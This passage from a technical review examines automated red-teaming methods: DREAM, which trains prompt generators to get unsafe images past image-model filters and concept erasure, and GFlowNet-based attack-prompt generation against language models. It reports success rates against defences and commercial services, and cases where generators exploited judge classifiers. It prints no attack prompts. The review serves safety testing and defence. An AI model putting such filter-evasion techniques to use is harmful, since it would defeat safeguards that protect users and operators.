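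### An energy for harm and an energy for variety

To define the harm energy, the tester describes the unwanted content in a short phrase. BLIP-2, a pretrained model that relates images to text, turns the phrase into a vector $t$ and the generated image into several vectors $z_1, \dots, z_k$, each of which captures a different aspect of the picture. The energy of a prompt $x$ is

$$E_{\text{harm}}(x) = -\max_i \cos(z_i, t).$$

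Suppose the unwanted content were bicycles. A street scene with a bicycle in one corner could still get a low energy, because only the best-matching vector counts. A picture of a motorcycle would probably get an energy between those of the street scene and a bowl of fruit. A yes-or-no bicycle detector would give the motorcycle and the fruit the same score, so training on its scores would not favor either one.

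This gradual signal is missing among blocked prompts. When a filter blocks a request, the system returns an all-black image, so these prompts presumably all have about the same energy, however close they came to passing the filter.

BLIP-2 measures how closely an image resembles a description, which isn't quite the same as how harmful it is. Li and colleagues therefore use a separate classifier for evaluation, the Multi-headed Safety Classifier (MHSC). A prompt that exploits a quirk of BLIP-2 counts as a success only if MHSC also labels the resulting image unsafe. This is better than scoring prompts with the same classifier the search optimised against, a practice that Wichers and colleagues found could double the apparent success rate.

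In principle, the harm energy and the entropy term should be enough to produce a spread of prompts. In practice, Li and colleagues found that the prompts were too similar. They suspect that the target distribution is itself lopsided, with a few obvious keywords and their near-synonyms holding most of the probability. So they add a diversity energy,

$$E_{\text{div}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,x'\sim p}\left[\cos(e(x), e(x'))\right],$$

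where $e(x)$ is the embedding of a prompt and $x$ and $x'$ are separate draws from the generator's distribution $p$. Training estimates this average from the pairs in a batch of 32 prompts. The full objective, which training minimises, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[E_{\text{harm}}(x)] + \lambda E_{\text{div}} + T\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log p(x)].$$

The paper leaves the values of λ and $T$ to its released configuration files.

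DREAM's objective contains no prior favouring readable text, but its prompts are still fluent because the generator starts as Gemma-2-27b-it, a 27-billion-parameter language model from Google, and training changes it little. A filter that rejects improbable text barely affects these prompts. Their success rate with the filter in place is 90.4% on Stable Diffusion v1.5, a widely used open image generator, compared with 0% for MMA-Diffusion.

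### A target that depends on the generator

Li and colleagues derive their objective for a fixed energy function, which gives each prompt a number regardless of what else the generator writes. But the diversity energy is defined over the generator's whole distribution, and a prompt's contribution depends on how similar it is to the generator's other prompts.

Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives the condition that the best distribution has to meet:

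$$p(x) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{E_{\text{harm}}(x) + 2\lambda\, s_p(x)}{T}\right).$$

Here $s_p(x)$ is the average similarity between $x$ and prompts drawn from $p$. The factor 2 appears because $x$ can be either member of a pair. This looks like a Boltzmann distribution, but $p$ appears on both sides, so one cannot write down the energies first and then sample from them. The objective still has a single optimum because it is convex in $p$. This convexity follows from $E_{\text{div}}$ being the squared length of the average prompt embedding, where each prompt's embedding is scaled to length 1.

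Suppose that, of the four prompts from the first section, A and B are rewordings of each other with similarity 1, while C and D are unrelated to every other prompt, with similarity 0. At $T = 0.1$, the ordinary Boltzmann distribution gives A 58%, and B and C 21% each. With λ = 0.1, the condition above gives A 48%, B 18% and C 34%. B and C have the same judge score, but C is now almost twice as probable as B because no other prompt in the set resembles it.

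That may be what a developer wants from a test set, but it means that a category's share of DREAM's output doesn't show how common or severe that kind of failure is. In the terms of the first section, the diversity energy moves the target away from representing failing prompts according to their scores and towards representing different kinds of failure.

### Estimating a gradient from queries

Neural networks normally train by backpropagation, which works backwards through every calculation to find how each parameter affected the result. This requires keeping the intermediate results in memory. Stable Diffusion v1.5 builds an image in about 30 denoising steps, each producing around 2.3 GB of intermediate results. Li and colleagues estimate that a single pass with a batch of 32 prompts would take over 2 TB. Backpropagation also can't work through a keyword filter, because the filter has no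 gradient.

They turn instead to simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), a method from 1992. It shifts all of the generator's parameters θ at once in a random direction Δ, measures the loss $L$ (the objective above), and then measures it again after the opposite shift:

$$g = \frac{L(\theta+\varepsilon\Delta) - L(\theta-\varepsilon\Delta)}{2\varepsilon}\,\Delta.$$

The update moves the parameters toward the side with the lower loss. Most random directions are nearly useless, but the errors average out over many of them. Each estimate takes two evaluations of the loss, however many parameters the generator has. *DiffZOO* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had already tested image generators using only queries and this general kind of gradient-free optimisation.

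The main text of *DREAM* calls the SPSA estimate unbiased, meaning that its average equals the true gradient. With a finite shift ε, this is true only for special losses, such as quadratic ones. For a single parameter with loss $\theta^3$, the true gradient is $3\theta^2$, but the estimate averages $3\theta^2 + 3\varepsilon^2$. The paper's appendix also gives a bias of order $\varepsilon^2$. SPSA gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the original loss averaged over random shifts of the parameters.

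At the paper's setting of $\varepsilon = 10^{-3}$ this bias is probably minor, and the noise is a much bigger problem. By the appendix's formula, the variance of one estimate is roughly

$$d\left(\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\sigma^2$ reflects the randomness in measuring the loss, since every evaluation uses fresh prompts and fresh images. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-3}$, the factor multiplying $\sigma^2$ inside the brackets is 500,000. Halving ε would cut the bias to a quarter and quadruple that factor.

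Li and colleagues reduce the noise with a variant they call gradient-calibrated SPSA, or GC-SPSA. It averages four estimates per step for the first ten steps, two for the next ten, and uses one after that. The reasoning is that the early steps have to find the right region, and later ones can tolerate more error. Over 300 steps this comes to 340 estimates, which require about 22,000 images. GC-SPSA also carries over part of the previous update:

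$$\hat g_t = \bar g_t + \gamma\,\frac{w_{t-1}}{w_{t-1}+n_t}\,\hat g_{t-1}.$$

Here, $\bar g_t$ is the average of the $n_t$ new estimates, $w_{t-1}$ is a running average of how many estimates earlier steps used, and γ is 1.2. The fewer the new estimates, the more weight the old direction gets. Once training settles at one estimate per step, the multiplier on the old direction approaches 0.6, and the method becomes ordinary momentum.

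If the true gradient hardly changes over a few steps, a multiplier of 0.6 improves the signal-to-noise ratio (the squared average of the estimate divided by its variance) by a factor of four. Averaging four fresh estimates would give the same improvement but would need four times as many images. The paper's proof that GC-SPSA has a better ratio relies on the same assumption, because it treats old gradients as current. A second theorem shows that training reaches a point where the gradient is small, up to error terms that further steps don't remove. The paper describes this as a guarantee of global convergence, but the theorem doesn't show that training finds the best generator.

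The experimental evidence for GC-SPSA is stronger. On CA, a version of Stable Diffusion trained to suppress unwanted concepts, GC-SPSA reached a 76.0% success rate in 12.8 hours, while plain SPSA reached 47.7% in the same time. With 15.4 hours, plain SPSA reached 61.8%, so it was still improving quickly. Some of the difference may come from GC-SPSA's longer steps. It adds old directions to the new one without rescaling, which can make its steps up to 2.5 times as long, and the comparison doesn't separate this effect from the reduction in noise.

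SPSA is one of several ways to train the prompt generator without backpropagating through the image generator. Reinforcement learning and GFlowNets also work, since they need only a score for each prompt and the gradient of the prompt generator's own log-probabilities. Li and colleagues tried a curiosity-driven form of reinforcement learning designed for testing language models. On CA it averaged 47%, with a standard deviation of 14 points over three runs, and its prompts were more alike than DREAM's (0.68 compared with 0.56). They suggest that when nearly all prompts fail to produce anything unsafe, the few that succeed receive large rewards and the prompt generator learns to repeat them. SPSA uses only averages over a batch, so it doesn't reinforce individual prompts. This explanation is plausible, but they adapted the rival method to image generators themselves, and they concede that careful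 tuning could improve it.

### What variety costs

A trained generator writes each prompt without knowing what it has already written, so it tends to repeat itself. DREAM counters this while sampling. Before choosing each token, it looks up how often the current favourite has appeared in earlier prompts, and sets the sampling temperature to

$$T_{\text{tok}} = \max\left(\frac{\log(1+f)}{\alpha},\ 0.8\right),$$

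where $f$ is that token's share of all tokens so far and α is a constant. This temperature applies to the choice of the next token and is separate from the $T$ in the objective. If the favourite is overused, the temperature rises and other tokens get more of a chance. The resulting prompts are no longer independent samples from the trained distribution, since each one depends on the prompts before it.

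The ablation on CA shows the effect of each addition:

| Version of DREAM | Success rate | Pairwise similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Without the diversity energy | 90.8% | 0.702 |
| With the diversity energy | 76.4% | 0.583 |
| With the token-frequency adjustment as well | 76.0% | 0.561 |

In a set of 1,024 prompts, the diversity energy cuts the number of successes from roughly 930 to 780. Average similarity can't show whether the smaller set covers more kinds of failure. The token-frequency adjustment loses almost no successes, but it also reduces similarity less. An ordinary penalty on repeated tokens brings similarity to between 0.575 and 0.579, so the adjustment improves on standard methods by about 0.015.

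The paper's error margins here are around 0.1 percentage points. They come from three rounds of sampling, apparently from one trained generator, so they leave out variation between training runs.

Li and colleagues also drew between 1,000 and 6,000 prompts and found that success rate and similarity hardly changed. They take this as a sign that the method scales. But both measures are averages, and for independent samples their expected values are the same at any sample size, even if the generator produced no new kinds of prompt after the first hundred. A count of distinct successes would be more informative. That count barely changed when Wichers and colleagues doubled their sample from a reinforcement-learning generator.

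### Success rates against models and filters

In the main experiments, Li and colleagues train a separate generator for each target and category, usually for about 300 steps, and draw 1,024 prompts from it. The target generates three images per prompt, and the prompt succeeds if MHSC classifies at least one of them as unsafe.

The table compares DREAM's success rate in each setting with the best rate among the ten rival methods and datasets. CA, ESD, UCE, SafeGen and RECE are image generators that researchers have retrained or edited to remove a concept. The last four rows show results for Stable Diffusion v1.5 with an external filter.

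| Target | Sexual content: DREAM | Sexual content: best rival | Violence: DREAM | Violence: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 92.2% | 91.8% (FLIRT) | 87.0% | 80.0% (JailFuzzer) |
| CA | 76.0% | 52.0% (P4D) | 77.3% | 64.4% (FLIRT) |
| ESD | 72.1% | 43.3% (P4D) | not tested | not tested |
| UCE | 89.0% | 59.9% (MMA-Diffusion) | 83.6% | 66.9% (MMA-Diffusion) |
| SafeGen | 81.6% | 61.9% (P4D) | not tested | not tested |
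| RECE | 91.3% | 52.2% (MMA-Diffusion) | not tested | not tested |
| Built-in safety checker | 64.7% | 51.9% (JailFuzzer) | 86.4% | 72.6% (FLIRT) |
| Image detector | 57.3% | 48.1% (JailFuzzer) | 83.7% | 76.0% (JailFuzzer) |
| Text detector | 62.3% | 48.3% (UnlearnDiffAtk) | 42.5% | 46.4% (JailFuzzer) |
| Keyword and gibberish filter | 67.4% | 59.1% (JailFuzzer) | 65.7% | 48.9% (FLIRT) |

On the concept-erased models, DREAM's rates range from 72.1% to 91.3%. The paper claims rates above 79% on all evaluated models, but its results for CA and ESD contradict this. DREAM has the highest rate in every case except violent content with the text detector in place, where JailFuzzer's rate is about four points higher.

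On the undefended Stable Diffusion v1.5, FLIRT's success rate for sexual content is practically the same as DREAM's, but DREAM's prompts are more varied, with a pairwise similarity of 0.50 compared with 0.77 for FLIRT. On the concept-erased models, DREAM's similarity is between 0.49 and 0.57. Two human-written collections, I2P (gathered from online forums) and Google's crowdsourced Adversarial Nibbler, score between 0.47 and 0.54 on the same models. By this measure, DREAM's prompts are almost as varied as those in the better of the two collections.

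Part of DREAM's lead comes from training on each target separately, which some rivals don't do. MMA-Diffusion's similarity score is the same for every target within a category, which is consistent with its using one fixed set of prompts throughout. The rivals' scores also depend heavily on the setup. FLIRT succeeded 30% of the time against a text classifier in *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (2025), while Li and colleagues report 8.5% for sexual content behind their text detector. Both numbers could be right because the filters and scoring differ, but a lead in one setup may not carry over to another.

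Combining defences lowers DREAM's success rate but doesn't block all of its prompts. With both a text filter and an image filter in place, 52.8% of its prompts for sexual content succeeded, compared with 7.6% for FLIRT. A keyword filter, the concept-erased ESD model and the built-in safety checker together reduced DREAM's success rate to 37.3%.

### How far to trust the judge

Li and colleagues checked MHSC on 256 images made with DREAM's prompts. It classified about 93% of them correctly and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the safe ones. A prompt counts as a success if MHSC flags at least one of its three images, so a prompt that produces only safe images could pass up to 19% of the time if the errors are independent. The rate must be far lower for some prompts, since Adversarial Nibbler scores only 0.7% on RECE. Still, false flags could inflate DREAM's figures by several percentage points.

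MHSC also misses some unsafe images. Li and colleagues put it in front of the target as a filter, and three of them judged whatever got through, deciding by majority vote. With the filter set to block 1% of harmless images, 43.3% of DREAM's prompts still produced at least one picture that the raters called unsafe. With it set to block 5%, the figure was 16.7%.

A larger study used 30 volunteers, all university students or staff. They looked at prompts from DREAM, I2P, MMA-Diffusion and FLIRT on three systems, with 30 prompts for each combination of system, method and category. DREAM had the highest success rate by their judgment too. The volunteers also rated sets of prompts for diversity on a scale from 1 to 5, and rated DREAM's about as diverse as the human-written ones. The study supports the ranking in the automated results. It is weaker evidence about coverage, because someone who reads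 30 prompts can tell whether they repeat each other but not what is missing.

The paper's stated limitations include possible bias in BLIP-2 and MHSC, the subjectivity of "unsafe" and "diverse", and GC-SPSA's use of only approximate gradients.

### Fine-tuning on the prompts

If DREAM's prompts cover more of the failures that exist, then training on them should also protect a model against prompts that other methods find. Li and colleagues tested this with a cross-attack test. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on each method's prompts in turn, using an algorithm called Safety-DPO, and then ran every method's prompts against every resulting model. These are the success rates for sexual content:

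| Fine-tuned on prompts from | I2P | P4D | FLIRT | MMA-Diffusion | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 51.5% | 78.0% | 91.8% | 91.0% | 92.2% |
| P4D | 21.6% | 16.0% | 31.6% | 33.3% | 52.0% |
| FLIRT | 15.5% | 28.0% | 11.7% | 23.3% | 45.0% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 23.7% | 32.0% | 30.0% | 13.3% | 44.8% |
| DREAM | 10.3% | 10.0% | 8.3% | 3.4% | 12.1% |

The model trained on DREAM's prompts resists FLIRT's prompts better than the model trained on FLIRT's own, but DREAM's prompts still succeed about half the time on models trained on other methods' prompts. This is the paper's best evidence that DREAM finds failures the other methods miss, and it doesn't depend on any measure of similarity between prompts.

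The advantage is smaller for violence. Training on MMA-Diffusion's prompts cut DREAM's success rate from 85.4% to 13.3%, and training on DREAM's own prompts cut it to 3.3%. The two models tied on FLIRT's and MMA-Diffusion's prompts. Some of the starting rates for violence differ from the paper's main results (for example, 60.5% for FLIRT instead of 74.4%).

The description of the experiment doesn't give the size of each training set. P4D takes half an hour per prompt, so its set may well have been much smaller than DREAM's. If so, part of the benefit comes from having more prompts. Generating prompts quickly is one of DREAM's selling points, but a developer would still want to know how much of the benefit comes from quantity.

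Fine-tuning once doesn't remove all the failures. When Li and colleagues trained the prompt generator for 50 more steps against the repaired model, its success rate was 21.8%, compared with 12.1% for the original prompts. They then alternated 50 steps of generator training with 50 steps of repair for about six rounds, and the two rates fell to 8.7% and 5.3%, respectively. The repaired model also became slightly worse at ordinary requests. Its CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, dropped from about 31 to 30.

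A prompt generator trained against one system can also work against others. Li and colleagues applied the generator trained on CA, unchanged, to three other concept-erased models, where between 57.4% and 77.4% of its prompts succeeded. After 50 steps of adaptation, about a sixth of a full training run, the range was 68.5% to 86.3%. Against the built-in safety checker, adaptation raised the success rate to only 48.3%, compared with 64.7% for full training. The concept-erased models seem to share many failures, and a filter that blocks images after they are generated leaves a different set.

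### Commercial services and an outside test

Li and colleagues also tested four commercial image services with 50 randomly chosen prompts from generators trained on local filters. By human ratings, 32% to 58% of DREAM's prompts succeeded, depending on the service, compared with 7% to 44% for MMA-Diffusion and 3% to 31% for FLIRT. The researchers gave the affected companies sixty days' notice before publication and restricted access to the prompts.

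In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) later ran 2,048 of DREAM's released prompts on newer versions of commercial services. On DALL·E 3, an image generator from OpenAI, 0.8% succeeded, compared with the 32.3% Li and colleagues had reported. None succeeded on the more recent GPT-Image-2.

Several things could explain the gap, and the published results don't separate them. Kharlapenko and colleagues count only explicit violations, while *DREAM* also counts images that are sexualised but not explicit. Li and colleagues averaged over sexual and violent content. OpenAI may have changed its filters in the meantime, perhaps in response to the disclosure. Kharlapenko and colleagues also have an interest in the result, because they are promoting a rival method. The later test used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as its judge, which Kharlapenko and colleagues calibrated against human labels.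 On nudity from DALL·E 3 it had a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.70, so its false alarms and misses roughly cancel and can't account for a fortyfold difference.

They also didn't train DREAM on any of these services. They tested a fixed set of prompts that had been written for other targets and was by then some months old. Li and colleagues warn that relying on fixed sets can give a false sense of safety, because the prompts that work differ from one system to the next. A developer who reran the old prompts on a new model and saw 0.8% would learn little about how the model would fare against a prompt generator trained against it.

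It is unclear whether that training would succeed on a strict system. Kharlapenko and colleagues trained two other kinds of generator against a local image generator with an adjustable filter. With a lenient filter, the curiosity-driven method reached 13.0%. With a strict filter, neither method found anything, even when it was first trained on the lenient one. Almost no prompts succeeded, so there was nothing to learn from. DREAM's harm energy gives partial credit for near misses, which should help with a model that has been trained to avoid unsafe content but still returns a picture. It would help much less with a filter that returns the same black image for nearly every attempt.

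## GFlowNet red teaming of language models

*Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) trains a small GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to generate prompts for language models. The aim is again for the generator to write prompts with the probabilities set by an energy function. The training method computes a separate error for each prompt, whereas Li and colleagues judge each change to their generator by the average result over a batch of images. The method needs no access to the target system beyond its text answers.

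### From molecules to prompts

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is trained to build objects step by step so that it produces each one with probability proportional to its reward. Early applications built molecules and used the estimated strength of binding to a protein as the reward. *Trajectory balance* (2022) writes the reward as $R(x) = e^{-E(x)}$, so a trained GFlowNet samples from a Boltzmann distribution, with the temperature absorbed into the energy.

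They compare the process to water flowing through pipes. Water enters at the empty object and divides at every choice, and the amount that reaches each finished object should equal its reward. The total amount of water is the normalising constant $Z$. For text, the choices are tokens, and the correct probability of a token is the share of the water reaching that choice that has to flow through the token. Suppose that, of the four prompts from the first section, A and B begin with one word and C and D with another. At $T = 0.1$, the generator should begin with the word shared by A and B 79% of the time, because those two prompts together hold 79% of the probability. During training, the GFlowNet learns to account for everything that could follow a word.

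Zhang, Malkin and colleagues (2022), in *Generative Flow Networks for Discrete Probabilistic Modeling*, use a GFlowNet in place of a Markov chain. A GFlowNet builds each object from scratch, so unlike the chain it doesn't have to cross the high-energy region between two modes. It can also learn from the low-energy objects it has already encountered and generalize to modes it has never visited. Zhang and colleagues note that this works only if the data contain regularities to learn. Generalization therefore doesn't help find kinds of failure that resemble none of the known ones. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) brought GFlowNet training to language models, for purposes such as sampling chains of reasoning, and Lee and colleagues build on it.

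Whitammer and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both point out that a GFlowNet is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a suitable entropy term when there is only one way to build each object, as with text written from left to right. The target distribution is therefore not new. GFlowNet training differs from this kind of reinforcement learning in its loss and in the prompts it can use.

### A reward with two exponents

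Lee and colleagues define the reward as

$$R(x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\log s(x,y)\right]\right) p_0(x)^{1/\gamma}.$$

Here $y$ is an answer from the target system, $s(x,y)$ is the judge's probability that the exchange is unsafe, and $p_0$ is the prior. A larger γ flattens the prior, just as a higher temperature flattens the judge's score. With γ = 1, this is the prior-weighted Boltzmann distribution from the first section, and the energy is the negative of the average log score.

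The experiments use $T = 0.1$ and γ = 1. If all answers to a prompt get the same score, the first factor is that score to the tenth power, so a prompt that scores 0.5 gets about a thousandth of the weight of an equally fluent prompt that scores 1.

Averaging the logarithms also sharply lowers the weight of prompts that fail only some of the time. If four of a prompt's five answers score 0.99 and one scores 0.01, its weight is about 10,000 times smaller than if all five had scored 0.99. Yun and colleagues average the probabilities themselves, which would make the weight only about 7 times smaller at the same temperature. The log-averaged reward almost removes such a prompt from the target distribution, although a developer may well care about a prompt that produces an unsafe answer four times out of five.

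The prior is GPT-2 fine-tuned on 3,003 harmful prompts from two existing datasets. This gives the generator a useful starting point but biases the target distribution towards the kinds of prompts in those datasets. Changing the temperature doesn't correct this bias between kinds of failure with equal scores.

### The trajectory balance loss

The training loss for one prompt is

$$L(x) = \left(\log Z_\theta + \log p_\theta(x) - \log R(x)\right)^2,$$

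where $p_\theta(x)$ is the generator's probability for the prompt and $\log Z_\theta$ is one extra number that training adjusts along with the generator. If the loss is zero for every prompt, then $p_\theta(x) = R(x)/Z_\theta$ everywhere. Probabilities add up to one, so $Z_\theta$ must equal the sum of all rewards, which is the true $Z$. Nobody has to compute that sum, because the loss can only vanish everywhere if the extra number has the right value. Whitammer and colleagues found it helpful to learn this number faster than the rest of the parameters.

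Suppose a generator currently writes each of the four prompts with probability 0.25, at $T = 0.1$ and with a flat prior. The true value of $\log Z$ is 9.55. The table shows the quantity inside the brackets, first with that value and then with a wrong one:

| Prompt | log R | Error if log Z = 9.55 | Error if log Z = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | −0.83 | −2.39 |
| B | 8 | 0.17 | −1.39 |
| C | 8 | 0.17 | −1.39 |
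| D | 1 | 7.17 | 5.61 |

A negative error means that the generator writes the prompt too rarely, and a positive error means that it does so too often. With the right $Z$, a training step on B alone would lower B's probability slightly, towards its target of 0.21, but with the wrong $Z$ the step would raise it. If all training prompts come from the generator itself, these mistakes cancel on average and only add noise, but they don't cancel if prompts come from elsewhere. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) later removed the estimate of $Z$.

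The judge's scores also add noise, since Lee and colleagues estimate the average log score from only five answers per prompt. This noise doesn't move the optimum of a squared-error loss, because averaging the log scores gives an estimate of $\log R$ that is right on average. But the noise can be large. At $T = 0.1$, one refusal among five otherwise unsafe answers shifts the estimate of $\log R$ by about 9.

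### Why stored prompts can be reused

Ordinary reinforcement learning computes its gradient as an average over prompts from the current generator, so prompts from an earlier version give the wrong average unless one corrects for the difference. Trajectory balance sets a condition that each prompt must meet separately, regardless of where the prompt came from. The proof that zero loss gives the right distribution requires only that the source of training prompts could in principle produce any prompt.

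The freedom to train on prompts from other sources is also the method's main defence against mode collapse. Whitammer and colleagues prove that training only on the generator's own prompts amounts to minimising the reverse KL divergence, which penalises missing modes only weakly. Prompts from other sources can expose the generator to failure-inducing prompts it has stopped producing.

For each training example, Lee and colleagues choose at random between two sources of prompts. One is the current generator, which half the time samples at a temperature drawn from between 0.5 and 2. The other is a *replay buffer*, a store of earlier prompts and their scores. The buffer lets training return many times to a successful prompt, even if such a prompt turns up only once in ten thousand attempts. It keeps each prompt's first score, so a prompt that scored too high by chance on its five answers stays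 overrated.

The run takes 5,000 steps with 128 prompts each. About half of those prompts are new, so the run produces about 320,000 new prompts and requires 1.6 million answers from the target. A thousand Langevin chains would require close to the same amount, but they would have to start over for the next thousand prompts.

### Three prompts that succeed equally

In theory, some choice of $T$ and γ gives a good mix of success and variety. Lee and colleagues found the choice difficult in practice, and they give three prompts as an illustration:

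| Prompt | Log judge score | Log-likelihood under the prior |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.06 | −83 |
| Second | −0.01 | −88 |
| Third | −0.04 | −26 |

The judge scores correspond to probabilities of 0.94, 0.99 and 0.96, so all three prompts succeed about equally well. But with both exponents equal to one, the third prompt gets $e^{57}$ times the weight of the first, almost entirely because of the prior. This is partly an effect of length, since a log-likelihood is a sum over tokens and the first two prompts are more than 50% longer than the third.

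Lowering $T$ is a poor remedy. To make the second prompt as probable as the third, $T$ would have to be about 0.0005. At that temperature, raising the judge score from 0.98 to 0.99 multiplies a prompt's weight by roughly a billion, even though the difference may be noise. Lee and colleagues expect a generator trained this way to exploit the judge's quirks with unnatural text. Raising γ to 25 would make the third prompt only about 10 times as probable as the first. But then a gibberish prompt with a log-likelihood of −200 would be only about 100 times less probable than the first prompt, and there are far more gibberish strings than sentences.

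The factor $e^{57}$ overstates the problem because it compares single prompts, and long prompts are individually improbable but extremely numerous. With γ = 1, if every failing prompt had the same judge score, the target would be the prior restricted to failing prompts, so long prompts would make up the same share of failing prompts as they do under the prior.

### The second stage

Lee and colleagues add a second stage to make the result less sensitive to these settings. During the first stage, they save every new prompt whose judge score is above 0.7 and whose log-likelihood under the prior is above −100. They then discard the trained generator and train the GPT-2 model they started from to make the saved prompts as probable as possible. This is maximum-likelihood training, the usual way to train a language model on a dataset.

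All three prompts in the example pass both thresholds and would count equally, so the factor of $e^{57}$ disappears. The resulting generator reproduces the mix of good prompts found in the first stage instead of the Boltzmann distribution defined by the reward. How common a category is in the test set then depends on how often it appeared during training, and so on the replay buffer, the sampling temperatures and when training stopped.

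Maximum-likelihood training minimises the forward KL divergence, so the generator should cover the whole collection, but not kinds of failure missing from it.

For Llama-2-7b-chat, one of the targets, the collection held 9,021 prompts, or about 3% of the new prompts written during training. The second stage made about 230 passes over them. A generator could partly memorise its examples with that much repetition, so counting how many final prompts are new would be a useful check.

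### Baselines and targets

The experiments cover five open models: GPT-2, Dolly-v2-7b, Gemma-2b-it, Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All were small when they were released and are now several generations old. The success rates therefore don't show how current systems would do, but the comparison between methods is still informative.

Lee and colleagues compare their method with two forms of reinforcement learning and a much simpler baseline. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, increases the probability of prompts in proportion to their reward. The second method, from *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), adds an entropy bonus and a novelty reward, and trains with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. A prompt's novelty reward falls as the generator writes more prompts similar to it in wording and meaning. The simpler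 baseline, *in-context learning*, shows GPT-2, without further training, five harmful prompts from the datasets and asks for another.

In the main comparison, each method wrote 10,000 prompts per target. On GPT-2 and Dolly, which have no safety training, the GFlowNet stage by itself achieved both a high success rate and high variety. Its success rate dropped sharply on the three safety-trained models, but the second stage raised it again. The two-stage method was the only one that combined success and variety on every target. REINFORCE collapsed to a single prompt. PPO with novelty never produced a prompt that scored above 0.2 against Gemma-2b-it or Llama-2-7b-chat, although it did moderately well against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

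Exact figures are available from a second experiment, in which each method trained against Gemma-2b-it and wrote 1,024 prompts. Lee and colleagues ran the same prompts on ten other models, four of which are in the table. The figures are success rates, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Gemma-2b-it | Llama-2-7b-chat | Llama-3-70b | Gemma-7b-it | Mistral-7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 18.3% | 8.1% | 20.3% | 24.9% | 25.5% |
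| REINFORCE | 98.45% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| PPO with novelty | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet alone | 11.57% | 5.2% | 13.2% | 14.7% | 43.6% |
| GFlowNet, two stages | 85.16% | 27.4% | 52.0% | 67.8% | 66.6% |

Of the methods compared, REINFORCE has the highest success rate on its own target model, but its prompts are nearly identical and fail completely on nine of the ten other models. Ranking the methods only by success rate on the target would therefore select the least useful test set.

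The two-stage prompts succeeded between 23% and 77% of the time on the other models. In a separate test, 65% of the prompts from a generator trained against Llama-2-7b-chat worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Small open models and a much larger commercial one evidently shared many failures, at least by the judge's assessment.

### How far the first stage gets from its target

The GFlowNet alone did worse than in-context learning on Gemma-2b-it and on nine of the ten other models, which is surprising because the method is supported by a proof. The paper's appendix gives 26.7% for in-context learning on Gemma-2b-it instead of 18.3%, which would make the gap larger.

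The GPT-2 model that serves as the prior succeeded with 3.9% of its prompts, or 15.0% according to the appendix, so the trained generator's 11.57% was hardly better and possibly worse. The target distribution doesn't explain this low rate. At $T = 0.1$, a prompt whose answers all score 0.9 gets a factor of 0.35, and one whose answers all score 0.1 gets a factor of $10^{-10}$. Even if only one prompt in a thousand from the prior reliably scored 0.9 and all the others scored 0.1, the prompts scoring 0.9 would make up nearly all of the target distribution. A generator that matched its target should therefore have succeeded almost every time.

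In Korbak and colleagues' terms, the problem is a poor approximation of the target distribution. Lee and colleagues suspect that safety training makes successful prompts too rare to learn from. Noise probably contributes too, because a single refusal can change the reward so much. Kwon and colleagues name unstable rewards as a cause of mode collapse in GFlowNet red teaming.

The first stage was still useful for finding prompts, even though its generator wrote few good ones by the end of training. In Lee and colleagues' experiments against Llama-2-7b-chat, GFlowNet training found 9,021 prompts that passed the thresholds, while PPO with novelty found none. A generator trained on those 9,021 prompts succeeded 62.7% of the time, with a pairwise similarity of 0.32.

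Results at different temperatures are consistent with this. Lee and colleagues repeated the training with the temperature $T$ set to values from 0.01 to 0.1, and to 1. The GFlowNet alone produced much less varied prompts at settings where it succeeded often, and it succeeded far less often at settings where its prompts were varied. After the second stage, the success rate was high and variety was good across the temperatures tested. A developer can therefore choose $T$ less carefully, but can no longer use it to control the final distribution.

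In the version published at ICLR 2025, replacing GPT-2 with the larger Llama-3.2-1B as the generator also raised the two-stage success rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 81.1% to 92.7%. Lee and colleagues report a significant gain in variety, but pairwise similarity fell only from 0.171 to 0.167.

### Training cost and new targets

Against Llama-2-7b-chat, the first stage took about 42 hours and the second about two, compared with 103 hours for PPO with novelty and 127 for REINFORCE. Reusing stored prompts presumably explains part of the difference, since the target doesn't have to answer them again.

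The stored prompts also reduce the work of testing a new model. A developer can run them on the new model, score the answers, filter again and repeat only the second stage. Lee and colleagues did this for five other models, using prompts from the Gemma-2b-it run, and got clearly higher success rates than with the original generator. This shortcut will miss a weakness specific to the new model unless training against the old one happened to produce a prompt for it.

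### The judge in training and in evaluation

The same judge supplies the reward and determines what counts as a success. For the safety-trained targets, the judge is Llama-Guard, a language-model safety classifier. It scores the prompt and answer together, so a toxic prompt may inflate the score, as in Wichers and colleagues' experiments. Without a separate judge for evaluation, it is hard to tell how many successes are real.

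When Lee and colleagues trained a generator against Llama-2-7b-chat with an older hate-speech classifier as the judge, the generator learned to elicit refusals that the classifier scored as toxic. In the four examples they print, the classifier scores these refusals between 0.72 and 0.96, while Llama-Guard scores them at 0.02 or less. REINFORCE and PPO with novelty exploited the classifier in the same way. Lee and colleagues switched to Llama-Guard because of this problem.

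Llama-Guard avoids that mistake, but it has limits too. Some of the prompts the paper lists as successful against Llama-2-7b-chat are garbled requests with more or less harmless answers, yet Llama-Guard scores them above 0.8. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier limits the method's performance.

### Safety fine-tuning on the prompts

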